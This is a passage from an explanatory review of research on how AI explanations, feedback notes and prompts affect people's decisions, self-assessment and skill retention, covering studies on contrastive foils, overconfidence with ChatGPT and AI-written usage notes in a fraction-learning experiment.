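The display could also misstate what people think. In a check with 50 new characters, the laypeople's model and the expert's model chose the same exercise for 60% of them. When the two models agreed during the experiment, the system used the second choice from the laypeople's model as the foil, but still told users that "many people" would choose it. Users who had the right answer in mind therefore read about a mistake they were not making.

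In the experiment, asking users what they thought brought no clear benefit, although it should solve this problem. People whose own choice served as the foil got 43% right afterwards, compared with 47% for those who saw a predicted foil, and they felt less free and less competent. This may be partly because they saw an ordinary explanation whenever they already agreed with the AI, and so saw fewer contrasts. People shown a random foil got 41% right, which was not significantly worse than 47%. The evidence that the explanation must match the user's own thinking is therefore weak. Much of the benefit may come from comparing any two reasonable options.

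A correct guess about the user's choice doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. One person may choose resistance training for Natalie because they overlooked her wish to be more flexible, and another because they believe that lifting weights makes people flexible. A comparison that stresses flexibility would remind the first person of what they missed. The second needs to learn that their belief is wrong, and may dismiss an explanation that only asserts that pilates is better.

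### Evidence that persuades or misleads

Merely mentioning an option can make people choose it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who rejected the AI's suggestion picked the foil significantly more often if they had been shown it. They picked random foils about as often as predicted ones, so the effect did not depend on the quality of the alternative.

An evaluative display avoids endorsing one answer but still affects which ones people consider. If the skin-lesion tool highlights three diagnoses and the correct one is among the other four, the doctor may never examine it. Giving users control also lets them look up only the evidence for the diagnosis they prefer. Similarly, some of the physicians who thought aloud about an AI's advice rechecked the data behind only one of the two diagnoses. A designer could require users to view the strongest evidence against their choice, but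 this would limit some of the freedom that Miller wants to preserve.

Teaching people through explanations adds a longer-lasting danger, because false facts might teach them mistakes that they would repeat when working alone. In the exercise experiment, the facts in the explanations were true even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing this kind of explanation only when the model is confident, which would help only if the model were more likely to be right when confident.

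People can also weigh the evidence perfectly and still reach a poor judgment, because the weights come from the model. Suppose the skin-lesion tool learned from unusual patients, and the true share of melanomas with a recent colour change is 40%, not the 80% the model learned. The correct probabilities would then be 29% for melanoma, 64% for basal cell carcinoma and 7% for actinic keratosis, but the doctor could not tell this from the screen. The house-price experiment included three houses for which the model was wrong with low uncertainty. In such cases, accurately displaying the model's evidence makes the wrong answer look reliable.

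Withholding recommendations may make the system's reliability harder to learn. A doctor who sees the tool's diagnosis and later gets the biopsy result can count how often the tool was right. If the tool only presents evidence, she has no diagnosis to check, and she may blame her own judgement for a mistake caused by the weights the tool gave the evidence. The developer would have to record which diagnosis the evidence favoured in each past case and how often that diagnosis proved correct.

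## Questions and feedback about the user's own performance

The explanations described so far don't give users feedback on their own performance. People who improved at choosing exercises after reading contrastive explanations did not seem to notice their improvement. A system can support users more directly by asking about their thinking or describing how they have been working, and it doesn't have to mention the AI's reasoning.

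### Higher scores and inflated estimates

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge their own work when an AI helps them. In the study, 246 participants worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school entrance exam. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

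Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who worked without AI in an earlier study. ChatGPT alone solved slightly more, 13.7. In a second experiment, the researchers added their own group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
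| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores as much as people with ChatGPT did, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones just as poorly. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5. The first experiment had seemed to show that AI makes people overestimate themselves more, but it compared them with people from another study. The safer conclusion is that ChatGPT improved people's answers without improving their knowledge of how good those answers were. The second experiment's comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly.

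In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone and how many they would have solved without it. Their average guess for ChatGPT was 17.7, about four too many, although a few impossible answers affect this average. Their average guess for themselves was 11.6, about two more than people in the earlier study had solved. Much of the inflated estimate may therefore have come from too much confidence in the AI, which a question that made people doubt their own reasoning would not correct.

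Working through the problems did not correct this overestimate either. Before starting, participants expected to solve 16.0 problems with ChatGPT, and afterwards they believed they had solved 16.5. More text from the model may not help. *Explaining Too Much?*, a follow-up by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues with 559 people, found that performance was the same with summaries of the model's reasoning trace as with the answer alone.

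### Who overestimates, and does AI literacy help?

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their score more than people who do well, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this effect disappeared with AI. Their claim depends on a statistical model with two equations:

actual share correct = Φ(s)

estimated share correct = Φ((s + b) / n)

Here s is the person's skill, b is a general tendency to overestimate, and n is the noise in their self-knowledge. The function Φ converts the result into a share between 0 and 1. When n is greater than 1, differences in skill have less effect on people's estimates, so weak and strong performers give more similar estimates than they should. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated b = 0.45 and n = 1.01 for people with ChatGPT, and b = 0.23 and n = 1.78 for the earlier group without AI. The equations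 then give these results for a weaker person (s = −0.5) and a stronger one (s = 1):

| Person | Actual share correct | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 31% | 44% | 48% |
| Stronger | 84% | 76% | 92% |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates and the stronger one underestimates. With ChatGPT, both overestimate, but the weaker person is still further off. In the raw data, too, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The extra noise disappeared from the model, but low scorers still had the least accurate estimates.

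In both experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21 and 0.20). *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's press statement about the research, quotes one of the researchers as saying that higher AI literacy "brings" more overconfidence. The correlations are too weak and indirect to show this. They account for only about 4% of the differences between people, and participants rated their own AI literacy, so people who overrate themselves in general would score high on both measures. Still, the results don't support the hope that a course on how language models work would be enough to make people's estimates accurate.

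Aalto University also reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, which may have left them with few cues for judging the answer. But participants in the first experiment sent 11,944 messages, or about 2.4 per problem, so some of them must have prompted it more often. The researchers suggest that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning further. This might expose gaps in their understanding, but neither experiment tested it.

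### Training users or taking over some of the monitoring

Tankelevitch and colleagues offer a broader account of what users need. They compare a person working with generative AI to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can communicate, judge the results and change the plan if necessary. She also has to decide whether to delegate at all.

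A user who asks for help with an email needs the same abilities. Self-awareness lets him recognise that he wants to report a delay and ask for more time. Well-adjusted confidence lets him judge whether he could write a better email himself and whether he would notice the wrong tone in a draft. If three similar prompts produce stiff prose, metacognitive flexibility lets him try something else, such as pasting in an earlier email as a model.

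Tankelevitch and colleagues propose that a system can either train users' metacognitive abilities, by supporting planning, self-evaluation and self-management, or reduce the need for them, through better explanations and more customisation options. For example, the system might show which words in the prompt led to a formal tone, list the steps it took, or state that it is unsure because the prompt does not identify the email's reader. The user would then have less to work out alone. It is still a hypothesis that explanations can take over some of the user's monitoring. This could fail if an explanation does not identify the real source of the problem, as the evidence on invented doubts and unfaithful reasoning traces shows.

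The evidence for training is better. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite meta-analyses in which metacognitive prompts and feedback moderately improved learning in computer-based courses. They also cite a field experiment with consultants, in which access to a language model improved creative performance mainly for those who used metacognitive strategies. The experiment's result fits the account by Tankelevitch and colleagues, though people who already plan and check their work may differ from others in many other ways.

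The two approaches can also conflict. Users who are always told when a prompt is vague get less practice at noticing it themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) uses the term "metacognitive laziness" for a related problem, in which people accept instant, fluent answers without checking them. The review set out to collect negative effects, so it can't show how often AI use leads to this problem.

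### Making people think first

A system that uses cognitive forcing might ask for the user's own answer first, or hide its answer until the user requests it. Buçinca and colleagues argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such measures can reduce overreliance.

In the later exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, however, choosing first did not protect people from the AI's wrong suggestions. Forming an opinion first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but it doesn't show them which to trust. Maier and colleagues similarly conclude from research on reliance that interventions can make people accept fewer wrong answers but rarely teach them to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

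"Are You Really Sure?" (Ma et al., 2024) examines the effects of calibrating people's self-confidence when they make decisions with AI. One way to calibrate it is to show users how their past confidence compared with their accuracy. Suppose a user is 90% confident on ten questions and gets eight right, and 70% confident on another ten and gets five right. She can hand over any question to an AI that is right 65% of the time. Because her confidence is always above 65%, she keeps all 20 questions and gets 13 right. If feedback shows her that she is overconfident by 15 points on average, she lowers her confidence to 75% and 55% on a similar set of questions. She then hands over the ten on which she is 55% confident and can expect 14.5 right answers, 8 from her and 6.5 from the AI.

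The feedback helps her because she was already less confident on the questions she found harder. Someone equally confident on every question would still not know which ones to hand over, and would need to learn what the questions they get wrong have in common.

### Feedback on how much work people hand over

Accepting an AI's answers may erode users' own skills, even when the answers are right. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, as people do with calculators and satellite navigation. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude that offloading to AI can make it harder for people to acquire skills and can weaken skills they already have, but that the risk depends on how people use AI. They also consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient.

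In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Fernandes and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT to practise mathematics did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than a control group in a later exam without it. According to Maier and colleagues, students with unrestricted access did not recognise this decline, so the problem was partly a failure to monitor their own learning. Students who mistake following a solution for being able to produce one see no reason to practise more.

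In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested whether feedback could change this. Their 704 participants, all UK adults, practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. One group practised without AI, and the other four had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and a complete answer only if asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

Two of the groups with the assistant also received a short note after each problem, which a language model wrote from a record of how the participant had used the assistant. The note described what the participant had asked for, explained what this meant for their practice and pointed out something to notice. Someone who had asked for the full solution might read that they had practised reading the working but not doing it, and then consider whether they could have named the first step themselves. A bar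 also showed how much of the work the assistant had done. The researchers told the model not to mention whether anything was correct, praise or blame participants, or recommend using the assistant less.

Two groups, one of which also received the notes, earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

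| Group | Problems with a complete answer requested | Correct on the final test | Underestimate of test score (out of 6) | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI and notes | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, notes and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received notes with the two that had the assistant but no notes. Those with notes requested complete answers on 5.1 percentage points fewer problems and scored 5.3 points higher on the test, about a third of one problem. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests, which the researchers had announced in advance and which count only effects in the expected direction. The evidence for better test scores is weaker than this suggests, because the 95% confidence interval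 runs from −0.1 to 10.7 points and so includes zero. People who received only the notes did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so the notes may at best have prevented a loss. Even that loss is uncertain, since the 3-point difference between the AI-only and no-AI groups was not significant.

The notes seem to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. About 38% of people who received only the notes asked for at least one, almost the same share as in the AI-only group. But after asking for one, people with notes asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them.

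People who could earn points but received no notes sought help on 77% as many problems as the AI-only group, yet did no better on the test. The points made all help less attractive, including help that might have been useful. A drop in AI use is therefore not enough to show that an intervention succeeded.

### Changing what people do without changing how well they judge themselves

The notes did not measurably improve monitoring. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted their test scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Such feedback could still affect metacognitive control, which depends on what people want and what they believe their options will achieve, as well as on their confidence.

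Suppose a student correctly estimates that she has a 40% chance of solving a fraction problem. She asks for the answer because she thinks reading it will teach her the method. After learning from a note that reading a solution gives her no practice at producing one, she asks for a hint on the next problem. Her estimate is still 40%, but she now sees what she loses by asking for the answer. Her later test score could improve through practice alone, without any change in how accurately she judges herself.

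The notes also gave people no help in judging their accuracy, because the model was not allowed to comment on it. Participants in every group underestimated their test scores on average, whereas participants overestimated their scores on the law-school problems, so they would have needed more confidence to be better calibrated. A note about how often someone relied on the assistant is unlikely to make them more confident.

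The experiment could also have missed a real improvement in resolution. Each person answered only six test problems, and the researchers had to exclude everyone who got all of them right or all of them wrong, which left 401 people. With groups of this size, a difference in AUC between the AI-only group and the group with notes would have had to be about 0.09 to be significant in a simple comparison. The AUC was only 0.05 higher in the group with notes.

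Alternatively, people may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. According to the instructions for the notes, their data would then look the same as if they had learned to regulate their own work. The notes gave no advice, but seeing a screen headed "Your AI use" after every problem may still have led people to think that less use was better. Giving another group equally frequent notes about something unrelated, such as how long they took, would help to separate the two explanations.

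### Effort, annoyance and repetition

Maier and colleagues suspect that having the assistant withhold answers until people asked for them also protected their learning. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas in an earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2026), 61% of participants said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. Having to ask adds a little friction but leaves the choice with the user. The experiment had no comparison group whose assistant gave answers immediately, so the effect of this friction remains a guess.

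Stronger restrictions have clearer drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which users found ways around the restrictions. They also describe a creativity task in which a language model asked people questions instead of generating ideas. This preserved the quality of people's ideas and their sense of ownership, but made the work feel harder.

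The notes did not seem to have this drawback. People who received only the notes rated their mental effort during practice at 7.2 on a nine-point scale, which was not significantly different from the AI-only group's 7.6. But the researchers did not ask whether the notes were annoying, and participants read only about ten of them. They took the test immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect would last a month.

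At work, a prompt that takes ten seconds to read and answer would take up almost 17 minutes a day for someone who uses 100 AI answers. That person would probably learn to dismiss it without reading it. The researchers anticipated this problem and told the model to keep the notes short and never to make the same point twice. A designer could also show prompts less often as a user's habits improve and bring them back if the old habits return. Showing fewer prompts would test whether the user had learned to ask the question unprompted, which matters more than whether they answer it when it appears.

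Friction makes the most sense when people want to keep a skill or when a mistake would be serious. Someone who wants a tax form filled in gains little from a question about whether they could have done it themselves, although they may still need a reason to check the figures.

### What a question cannot supply

A prompt can make users stop and think, but they still need something to base their judgment on. In the law-school experiments, paying people for accurate estimates did not stop them from overestimating their scores. Knowing that ChatGPT solves about 13.7 of the 20 problems would have helped more. If all participants had given that number as their estimate, their average estimate would have been off by only 0.7 problems in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

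A general reminder would not help users decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a user has time to recheck five of ChatGPT's 20 answers, of which about six are wrong. If she picks five at random, she can expect to find 1.5 of the errors. If the system marks five answers for her to recheck, and usually 60% of the marked answers are wrong, she can expect to find three. Repeating the reminder might persuade her to check more answers, but it would not help her choose which ones.

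Information about the AI's reliability has the opposite limitation. Suppose a student's assistant never makes a mistake with fractions. A confidence score of 100% on every answer would be perfectly calibrated, and she would be right to trust it. But she could accept every answer and still fail a test without the assistant, because the score wouldn't measure how much of the work she had learned to do herself.
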